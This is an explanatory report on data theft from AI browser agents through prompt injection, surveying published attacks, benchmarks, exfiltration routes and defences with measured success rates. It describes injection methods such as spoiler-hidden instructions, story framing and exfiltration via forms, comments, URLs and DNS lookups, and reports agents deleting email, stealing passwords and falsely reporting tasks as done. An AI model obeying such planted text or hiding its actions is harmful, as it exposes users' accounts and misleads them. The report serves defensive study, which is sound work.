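About 100 runs of each version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the theft rate from 50% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% with the same reliability would take nearly 400 runs of each. Testing the game and the plain task, each with the four versions of what the user says, would take 800 runs per product at 100 runs each, compared with the 225 replays per model that the institute ran.

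## How data leave a logged-in account

In the BioShocking test, agents moved credentials from GitHub to the attacker's page. For about 30 years, browsers have enforced a rule that stops ordinary websites from moving data this way, and AI browsers still enforce it. The rule didn't stop the agents because it applies to code inside web pages, and an agent reads and types from outside them.

### The same-origin policy

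Web pages contain small programs called scripts, which the visitor's browser runs. Without some restriction, a script on a hostile page could request the visitor's inbox, and the browser would attach the mail site's cookie and hand over the messages. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to an article from the University of Washington, prevents this. A script can normally read another page only if both pages have the same origin, which consists of three parts of a page's address:

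origin = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is http or https, the host is the name of the site, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the site's server. If an address leaves out the port, as most do, the browser uses 80 for http and 443 for https.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has the origin (http, www.example.com, 80). The page `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` has the same origin, because the file name makes no difference, so the browser lets a script on one read the other. But `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has the origin (https, www.example.com, 443), so the browser doesn't let a script on the first page read it, even though the two addresses probably belong to the same owner. Dropping the "www." would also change the origin.

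The same-origin policy mainly restricts what a page can read from other sites. A page can still link to another site or submit a form to it, so a hostile script has always had ways to send data out. But it couldn't read the user's other accounts to get data worth sending.

A script that followed BioShocking's redirect to GitHub could not have read the page that came back, but an agent can. It opens the user's GitHub page as the user would, and the text enters the model's context. The agent then types that text into the attacker's page. The browser doesn't block this because no script on the attacker's page has read anything from GitHub.

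People also copy data between sites, and the policy has never stopped them. Wang and colleagues accept copying that the user does or approves, but count it as a violation when software moves the data without the user's explicit involvement. The browser can't easily tell the two cases apart, because the agent's typing looks much like the user's.

### The University of Washington tests

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven products handle this boundary. They wrote on a simple web page that Alice liked cats. In a frame on that page, they displayed a page from another domain, where they had written that she liked horses. Many advertisements are displayed in frames like this. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An agent that mentioned horses had read content that the outer page's own scripts could not read.

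They ran similar tests with separate tabs, password fields and text boxes:

| Product | Reads framed pages from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs alongside the current one | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, with auto browse |
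| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that the agent performed the action at least once. A "no" is weaker evidence, because the agent may have been able to perform the action but refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried at least three times, each in a new chat, before recording a failure. In some cases the reason for the failure was clear. For example, Firefox passed its chatbot only the text of the outer page, in a message the user could see, so the chatbot could not have read a frame.

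The first four products in the table can read across the boundary and type into a web page, and an attacker needs both abilities to steal data. Copilot could read several tabs at once, but in these tests it could not enter what it read into a web page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft on Atlas. The user opened the attacker's page, which had a page from another site in a frame, and asked for a summary. The attacker's page contained instructions for the agent to include the framed page in the summary and type the result into a box. The text in the box was submitted automatically, which sent the framed page's contents to the attacker.

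This version, in which a hostile page steals from a site framed inside it, would rarely work on a bank or webmail site, because many sites with private content can't be framed by other sites or load in the frame without the user's login. But the attack also worked when a hostile frame stole from the page around it. That is more worrying, because an advertisement in a webmail page could read the user's mail.

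The researchers did not complete the theft on Gemini, Claude's extension or Comet. All three met the conditions for it, but the simple injections that worked on Atlas failed on them.

An agent that can act on several sites can also change things on them. In another demonstration, a page embedded in another page contained an instruction for Claude's extension to add text to the outer page. Claude asked the user for permission and made the change after the user agreed. If an injection worked and the agent didn't ask first, one site could use the same ability to submit a form on another in the user's name.

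### How often the data leak

SOPBench, a benchmark Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how often agents leak data between sites. In each main test, the user first asks the agent about something on a private page, such as where their latest order is going, then gives it an ordinary task on another site, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has planted text on the second site that tells the agent to write the private information there.

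The private pages cover ten kinds of account: shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, human resources, documents, health insurance and pharmacies. The receiving pages imitate five sites, X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, and pairing each with each kind of account gives 50 combinations. Almost all the pages were synthetic, so the tests put no real person's data at risk. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted, so the scoring probably missed some partial or reworded leaks.

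The researchers tested five browsers. They ran the three open-source browsers 100 times on each combination. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran those only three times per combination.

How often data leaked depended heavily on where it would go. BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked data into Google Forms in an average of 98% of runs, compared with 20% for Reddit. The rate for Google Forms was 100% for nine of the ten kinds of account and 81% for the tenth, while the rate for Reddit ranged from 3% for human resources pages to 42% for shopping.

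The most likely reason for the gap is that forms are meant to collect personal details, so an agent has little reason to treat a field for an address or a policy number as suspicious. Posting someone's prescription under a Reddit thread is much more unusual. The attacker also had more control in the Google Forms tests, because anyone can create a form and write all of its text. On Reddit, the attacker could add only a post or a comment.

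Agents are not safe on Reddit despite the low attack success rate there. The average rose to 54% when a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and kept the most successful versions. With OpenAI's o3 model in the same browser, even the handwritten text succeeded on Reddit in 30% to 96% of runs, depending on the kind of account.

Three runs are too few to show how reliably an attack works for any one combination in Comet or Atlas. An attack that works 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. The totals across all ten kinds of account are more informative. Atlas leaked data into forms in 29 of 30 runs, onto Reddit in 20 and onto GitHub in 12. Comet leaked data into forms in 28 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on which of three models it used. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's blunt instructions a few months earlier, but that refusal did not predict how it would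 respond to better-written ones.

None of these injections was a story or a game, so SOPBench can't show whether fiction would have raised the rates. The handwritten ones looked like ordinary parts of the page, such as a note about replies on X or instructions for handling an issue on GitHub. But the answer box in LayerX's puzzle was much more like a form than a Reddit comment, and forms leaked the most even without a game.

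SOPBench also made the attacker's job easier in two ways. The user had already asked the agent to read the private information, so it was in the model's context before the attack began, whereas LayerX's page had to send the agent to fetch private data. The planted text asked for the specific information the user had just looked up, which a real attacker would have to guess.

Some data leaked without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a private page in a frame on another site and had the user ask BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. The private information ended up in the box every time. Whether this counts as a leak is partly a matter of definition, since the user asked for a summary of everything on the page. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

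### Text on a page

Once a user has signed in, most of what their accounts hold is displayed as ordinary text. The SSH credentials in BioShocking were in a file that GitHub displayed, and the SOPBench agents leaked data such as card details, travel plans and medical records from similar pages. This kind of data is the easiest for an attacker to get, because reading pages is a basic function of the agent.

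All seven products in the Washington study read pages as they appeared to the signed-in user, including parts the user would have to scroll down to see. Atlas's agent mode did this only when its logged-in setting was on. Some products also read text that the page hid from the user.

Trail of Bits demonstrated two such thefts on unnamed AI browsers. In one, the agent opened a service where the user had an account and took the user's name from the welcome message. In the other, it searched for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's location from the cities in the results. No page had stated the location, so a filter that looks for addresses or account numbers might have missed it.

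### Passwords in forms

A password field displays dots to hide the password from onlookers, but the page still contains the characters. Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed a word into such a field and asked each agent what it was. Atlas in agent mode and Claude's extension both gave the word. Browsers fill saved passwords into the same kind of field, so an agent might be able to read those too, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test this.

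An attacker can also get the agent to type a password into a fake login page. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, saying that the visitor had to log in to continue. The pop-up had a close button and a login button, which led to a page the attacker controlled. They then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as looking up information or comparing products. The attacker did not know which task the agent had.

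The first tests used an open-source agent called Browser-Use with four models. On average, the agent clicked the login button in 93% of runs and entered sensitive information in 86%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always filled in the form once they had clicked. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped halfway or went back to the user's task. The tendency to finish a task, which users generally want, made the theft more likely.

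The attack also worked on two other open-source agents running GPT-4o. Its success rate across all three agents ranged from 68% to 89%. Guo and colleagues did not test Comet, Claude's extension or any other commercial AI browser.

In LoginTrap, the researchers supplied made-up login details with each task, as if the user had pasted them into the chat. An agent that never sees the password can't type it into a fake page. Password managers normally check a site's address before filling anything in, so they should refuse to enter the user's real password on a copy of the site at another address. LoginTrap is therefore strong evidence against giving an agent a password in a chat message, but much weaker evidence of a risk to passwords that the model never sees.

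An earlier attack, described in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025), needed no believable excuse. The researchers used a search program to find a string of text that would make an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, send login details elsewhere. The string got the username, the password or both on 6 of 11 login pages not used in the search. Other strings found with the same method failed on two other models, so an attacker would probably need to know which model the victim's browser uses.

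### One-time codes in email

Many sites email a short code to check that the person signing in owns the account. This works because only the owner should be able to open the mailbox, but an agent can open it too if the browser is logged in.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave published *Agentic Browser Security*, which describes an attack on Comet that used such a code. The attack began with a Reddit comment that hid its instructions behind a spoiler tag, which blanks out text until a reader clicks on it. The user's only action was to click Comet's button for summarising the page while viewing the thread.

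Comet's agent then opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It went to a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different site where the user was not signed in, and requested a login code. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the code. It then posted the email address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. An attacker who saw the reply in time could use these details to take over the Perplexity account.

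The attack involved three sites, and the same-origin policy stops scripts on each site from reading the others' pages. Chaikin and Sahib call that policy effectively useless against this kind of attack.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. The attack appeared to have stopped working by 13 August. After publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this type of attack and reported it again.

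### Cookies

An agent that can only read and click on pages normally has no access to the user's cookies, but it can use the accounts without seeing them. A copied cookie is valuable to an attacker because it may keep working on their own computer after the agent has stopped.

An agent that can run its own scripts is more dangerous because scripts can read some cookies, though careful sites mark the cookies that keep users signed in as off limits to scripts. Claude's extension was the only product in the Washington study that would run a script at the researchers' request, and it did so even inside frames from other sites. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with the extension for this reason.

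Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how a hostile email led the extension to expose cookies and emailed codes and to let the researchers take over accounts on other services. The firm reported the findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026.

### Password managers

An attack by Zenity Labs on Comet reached saved passwords, which BioShocking did not. The firm reported the attack to the vendors in November 2025 and announced it on 3 March 2026 (Zenity, 2026).

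Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on a user with the 1Password extension installed in Comet. By default, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions much further down. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent opened the user's vault of saved passwords, found a login and revealed its password. It then sent the username and password to the attacker and told the user it had finished the task.

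Comet could not read masked passwords in the Washington tests, which took place about three months after Zenity Labs reported its attack. The two results are compatible because the agent in Zenity's attack clicked the control that displays the password, as a user would, and masking protects little if the agent can turn it off.

In a second version, the agent changed the password for the 1Password account. It also collected the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires when someone signs in on a new device. With both, the attacker could take over the vault. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity, would have blocked that takeover but not the theft of individual passwords from the unlocked vault.

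Zenity Labs wrote part of its instructions as a short story about a woman called Alice guiding her assistant, and mixed Hebrew with English, to make safeguards less likely to recognise the text as a malicious order. Apart from BioShocking, this theft is the closest in this inventory to fictional framing. But Zenity Labs did not report results from a plainly worded version for comparison. The text also imitated the format of Comet's internal reminders, which may have mattered more than the story.

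1Password responded by adding settings that turn off the automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Zenity Labs says the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but users had to turn them on. Perplexity improved its detection of such injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users block it from chosen sites.

### The ways out

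After the agent reads a secret, the attacker still has to move it somewhere they can see it. The demonstrations did this in several ways, nearly all of them using actions an agent performs in ordinary work.

The simplest way to get data out is through a form on a page the attacker owns. The attacker receives whatever the agent submits, as in LayerX's game and the theft from Atlas. A form can also submit itself once it contains text, so an agent that pauses only before pressing a "submit" button could pause too late.

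An attacker can have the agent post stolen data in a public comment, which avoids the need for a website to receive it. In Brave's attack, the agent posted the stolen code on Reddit, where the attacker could read it. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have helped, because the agent visited only well-known sites. The drawback for the attacker is that other people could see the comment too.

Attackers can use private messages to get data out of a logged-in account. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their latest message, the agent followed the instructions in it and collected the names of contacts or parts of other conversations. If the agent had a tool for interacting with the page, it could then send this information back through the same chat.

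Applying the same-origin policy strictly to agents would not have prevented the leak in the Instagram case, because the private conversations and the attacker's chat have the same origin. For the same reason, it would not stop an agent from copying a file from a private GitHub repository into a public comment on GitHub.

Web addresses can also carry data. An address may include extra text after the name of the page, such as the user's search terms on a search engine. When a browser opens the address, it sends that text to the site's server, which can record it. Zenity Labs got the password out of the 1Password vault this way. The agent only had to open a page, without filling in a form or posting a message. Agents open pages constantly, and opening this one triggered no separate request for approval.

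Restricting the agent to trusted sites would not stop every leak. Trail of Bits put stolen data into the name of a non-existent subdomain of a trusted site, such as Wikipedia. The browser has to look up the name before it can connect, and anyone who can watch the unencrypted lookup can read the data. The firm also had an agent include stolen data in a Google search along with very unusual words. Google lets website owners see which searches lead people to their pages, so an attacker whose page contained those words could see the search and the data in it.

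Another of Trail of Bits' attacks quietly signed the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker. A hostile page contained a sign-in link for that account, and the agent opened the link while summarising the page. If the user didn't notice, the attacker could see anything they then typed or saved there. A check on what the agent sends would miss this attack, because the agent sends no data and the user enters it later.

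## Training and filters that resist a false frame

Nearly all of these thefts depend on the model following text that an attacker wrote. To try to prevent this, vendors train the model to ignore such text and add filters that check what it reads and does. Both defences have improved a great deal since 2025, at least against the attacks that vendors use in their own tests. It is less clear how much they help against a game that the user has asked the agent to play.

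### Ranking instructions by source

One kind of training teaches a model to prioritize instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers described it in 2024 and called it the "instruction hierarchy". The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools, including web pages, comes last.

The developer collects or generates conversations in which a lower-ranked text contains an instruction, and pairs each conversation with the response the model should give. In some, the instruction fits the user's request, and the model should follow it. For instance, the user might want a form filled in, and the form asks for the date in a certain format. In others, the instruction conflicts with the request. A user might ask for a summary of a recipe on a page that also contains an order to email the user's contacts. The model should then write the same summary it would have written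 without the order. Training on many such pairs makes the right responses more likely.

This makes the model tend to follow the ranking, but the model still has to recognise where a text came from and whether it conflicts with something ranked higher. Role confusion can make it mistake the source, and LayerX's game makes the conflict hard to recognise because nothing on the page openly contradicted the user's request to win. The game conflicted with the developer's rules, which presumably included one against giving away credentials. Such a rule outranks anything in the game, but the agent has to notice that the rule applies to a line of text in a puzzle.

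Ranking by source also gives little protection when the user supplies the hostile text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that users paste in. One plausible reason is that pasted text reaches the model labeled as user input, so a model trained to follow input with that label will also follow instructions in the pasted text.

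### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can only train a model on attacks they know about. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find new ones.

The attacking model writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts the actions and private reasoning the Atlas agent would produce on reading it. The attacker uses this output to see where the attack went wrong, then rewrites the injection and tries again, repeating the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks to make it more likely to produce similar ones. This method suits the problem because an attack may take many steps, and it is clear only at the end whether it worked.

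OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that still succeeded. It also used records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI writes that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers had missed.

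OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers here because it can read reasoning that it hides from everyone else. But its account includes no success rates from before or after the training, so the training's benefit is hard to judge. It also doesn't mention LayerX's game. LayerX had reported BioShocking to OpenAI 53 days earlier and later recorded it as fixed in Atlas, but OpenAI attributes the December update to attacks its own attacker discovered.

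An attacker of this kind could presumably discover game framing on its own if it worked. Whether it would learn to exploit a user's request to play a game depends on the tasks in the simulator. The resignation email conflicted with the user's request for an out-of-office reply, and OpenAI aimed to teach agents to ignore hostile instructions and keep to what the user wanted. An agent trained this way may still copy the credential if the user wants to win a game.

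Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way. It puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. It collects attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library for training later models and filters.

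### Filters on pages and on actions

A filter can catch an attack that gets past the model's training. Anthropic uses different kinds of filters for what Claude reads and what Claude does.

The first kind of filter scans each tool result, such as the text of a page or an email, before Claude acts on it. If it detects a likely injection, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. The second kind reviews the action Claude is about to take, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, and blocks it if it doesn't match the user's original request. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 argues that an attack would have to defeat both filters independently to succeed.

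LayerX's game might get past the first filter fairly easily, because a false sum and an instruction to copy a code don't look much like the usual orders to ignore the user. The filter on actions has a better chance of stopping the attack. It would probably allow the agent to open the "/code" address, since that is a move in the game, but typing an SSH credential into a puzzle is a strange way to carry out a request to play. The filter could catch this if its input showed that the text was a credential and came from GitHub.

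A filter could also make the same mistake as the agent. If it treats "win the game" as covering whatever the game requires, it would approve the last move, and one false frame would defeat both filters.

### Success rates for browser use

Most of the published success rates for browser use come from Anthropic. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported the first in August 2025, when the company offered the extension to 1,000 users. When the extension acted without approval for each step, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. New safeguards reduced this to 11.2%, which Willison called "a catastrophic failure rate". In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them.

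Anthropic has since changed the test several times:

| Date | Attacks | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | Pilot version of the extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker combining known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
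| Summer 2026 | The same attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with filters on pages and actions |
| September 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 110 environments, 10 attempts in each | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09%, in auto mode |
| September 2026 | The same attacks | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0%, in auto mode |
| September 2026 | The same attacks | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0%, in auto mode |

In the summer test, Opus 5 resisted the same attacks far better than Opus 4.5 did, even without filters. By then, no attack in the pilot's test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, so Anthropic retired that test as too easy.

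The results for Opus 4.5 also show how much a success rate depends on the attacker. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on the model with its new safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. Stronger attacks the following summer succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model and the best safeguards of that November. The filters had cut the rate by more than four-fifths in the first test, but they cut it by only about a twentieth in the second. (Anthropic had also changed how it graded the attacks and whether the model reasoned before acting, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.)

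Opus 5 drew particular enthusiasm in July, after Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal". The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gave a more cautious account, reporting that 3.70% of attacks succeeded with auto mode off.

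The September test made 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 in auto mode and none succeeded, but a small risk could remain. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes one time in 20. However, the test made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and attempts in the same environment are not separate tests. If only the environments count as independent, attacks could succeed in as many as 2.7% of such environments and still fail in all 110 one time in 20.

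The red-teamers had also developed the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. But Anthropic made the test harder by choosing environments in which the model always encountered the attack. It says the few successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios.

Fable 5.1's result includes attempts that were partly handled by an older model, Opus 4.8. When a separate filter suspects that a request involves hacking, the software passes the request to Opus 4.8. This happened in 11% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded in about 17% of attempts when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with about 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. The hacking filter had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, though auto mode stopped all 29 attacks.

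### OpenAI and Google

The closest comparison with other companies' models comes from the security firm Gray Swan. It holds public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, but it has no separate category for browsers.

In the version of the benchmark Anthropic published in September 2026, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. The rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The only figure for a recent OpenAI model comes from a smaller version of the benchmark in July, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0%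 of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Space Lab.

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt-injection filters, so the comparison may understate Anthropic's lead. But the benchmark left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. The scores also change when the benchmark changes. Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

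Smaller models tend to lag in some of these settings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who adapted to it. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen, as many browser agents do.

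### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks shows how it copes with tricks its designers could have seen, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The attacker moves second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches, reinforcement learning and human testers to adjust each attack until it worked. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

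Anthropic cites that work in explaining why it now tests its models against attackers that learn. One of them is Shade, a program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trains it on earlier Claude models, using the test's own scenarios, and then runs it on the newest ones with 200 attempts per scenario. In September Anthropic published results from two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks:

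| Model, with reasoning switched on | First version, no filter | Second version, no filter | First version, with page filter | Second version, with page filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 appeared nearly safe until it was tested against a stronger attacker. The filter on tool results still blocked most of the stronger attacks on it, but at least one got through in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because a criminal would not know the scenarios in advance and would risk detection by trying 200 times. That seems fair for an attack on one company's private system, but it is less reassuring for a browser extension, which anyone can buy and practise on at home.

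Anthropic did not use an attacker of this kind in its browser test. It did use Shade on agents operating a computer through its screen, where 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But that test used a different version of the attacker and 14 different scenarios, so it doesn't show how the model would fare if Gray Swan put the same extra effort into that setting.

Independent researchers have also found much higher attack success rates than those in Anthropic's browser tests. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker with over 200 strategies developed attacks for 3,876 tasks, and a program checked whether each attack had taken effect, for example by making a payment. When a third party planted the attack, agents built with Google's toolkit failed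 55.7% of the time. Claude Code, the most resistant agent, failed in about a quarter of tests.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's. Chen and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were not the newest by autumn 2026, and kept attacks that had worked on a stand-in agent. They also let the attacker tamper with the agent's tools and files of reusable instructions, and both methods worked better than placing text in the environment, which is where an attacker's web page would be for an AI browser. The overall rates therefore probably exaggerate what a web page alone could do. SOPBench is closer to a browser user's situation but used older products.

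In DTap's tests, agents resisted attacks involving payments and shopping better than attacks through email, messages and calendars, perhaps because payments look more dangerous. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits also often refused a harmful action only after carrying it out. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because the agents issue several commands at once. A filter that checks the agent's written reply would find a refusal after the data had been sent, so the filter has to check each command before it runs.

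### Tests that leave out the story

None of Anthropic's browser tests gives a separate success rate for attacks that use fiction, role-play or games. The tests may include such attacks, but their results are averaged with the rest. The same is true of the Gray Swan figures that Anthropic reports.

Some evidence suggests that a model can get better at resisting prompt injection while getting worse at resisting fictional framing. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, including in browsers. But according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic's own tests showed that the model was more susceptible to harmful requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups. Those requests came from the user, so the weakness was to jailbreaks rather than injection. Still, a better injection score alone doesn't show that a model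 would refuse the last move of LayerX's game.

In one encouraging example from the Fable 5.1 card, a user asked for a scene in a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote about the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the story. An agent on a puzzle page needs to make the same distinction, but one example from a chat is weak evidence that it would.

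Vendors could fill much of this gap with little effort by labeling the attacks in their existing libraries by pretext and publishing a rate for each label. To measure the effect of a story, they would also need to run the same theft without the story.

### An alarm for suspended rules

LayerX proposes a defence specifically against fictional framing, called a context check. It says an agent should raise an alert when its surroundings change to something that contradicts reality, particularly when a page uses language such as "rules don't apply here". LayerX doesn't explain how to build the check or who should receive the alert, and it hasn't published a test of it.

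The simplest filter would search pages for phrases that set up a false frame. An attacker could avoid it by choosing other words or by using none, as in LayerX's game, where the agent learned from a rejected answer that 2 + 2 was not 4. A language model could do better by judging whether the page as a whole describes an unreal world. Even this might miss the kind of frame that worked best on Mouzouni's coding agent, which was told only that it was solving a puzzle with hidden clues, because that doesn't contradict reality.

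The check would also flag many harmless pages. People ask agents to summarise novels, look up board game rules, find a way past a video game level or help a child with a logic puzzle about a village of liars. Teachers write exercises that begin by supposing there is no gravity. Articles about BioShocking describe a page where normal rules don't hold, and a reader may well ask an agent to summarise one.

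False alarms become a serious problem because hostile pages are rare. Suppose that one page in 100,000 is hostile, and that the check detects 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, but the first is not far-fetched. Khodayari and colleagues' survey found roughly one injection for every 78,000 addresses, most of them not attempts at theft. Among 100,000 pages, the check would produce:

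true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,050

A user whose agent opens 200 pages a day would see two false alarms daily and a real one about once every year and a half. Most people would stop reading the alarms long before then. Detecting every attack would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless pages. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag at most about one harmless page in 105,000.

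At these false-alarm rates, the check is close to useless if an alarm interrupts the user or blocks the page. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a warning to the model's input, as Anthropic's page filter does, because the agent can still summarise the novel.

A better use of the check would be to combine it with a check on actions. The software could note quietly that a page looks like a game, and raise an alarm only if the agent is about to type in text that it copied from another site. Suppose this happens on one in 1,000 of the honest pages that the first check flags. The 1,000 false alarms would fall to one, while an attack that gets as far as typing in the stolen text would still set off the alarm, provided the first check had flagged the page. About half of the alarms would then be true. (That figure of one in 1,000 is also invented, and a vendor would have to measure it.)

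### What a one per cent success rate means

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 encounters is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that resists 99% of attacks would probably give way at least once in 100 encounters. If one page in 100,000 is hostile, an ordinary user who visits 200 pages a day would take about 137 years to encounter 100 attacks, and the risk of an attack succeeding in any one year would be about 0.7%. But an attacker who targets a particular person could send them 100 hostile emails in a week.

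An attacker whose page or email works 1% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents can expect about 100 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. A million users who each face a 0.7% yearly risk of theft would suffer about 7,000 thefts a year.

Repeated prompt injection attempts don't behave as if they were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly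 have succeeded. The model seems to resist nearly every attempt in some situations and fail quickly in others.

In Anthropic's September browser test, all 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without filters came from 10 of the 110 environments. If every attempt had had the same 2.64% chance of success, about 26 environments would have had at least one successful attack. In the 10 environments where attacks succeeded, 29% of attempts worked, and an attacker who found one of them would have no reason to try the other 100.

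## Limits on what the agent can read, send and do

Even a model that resists 99% of attacks is sometimes fooled, so some defences assume it will be. They restrict what a fooled agent can access or send, and most of them work the same way whether the attacker used a game or a forged instruction.

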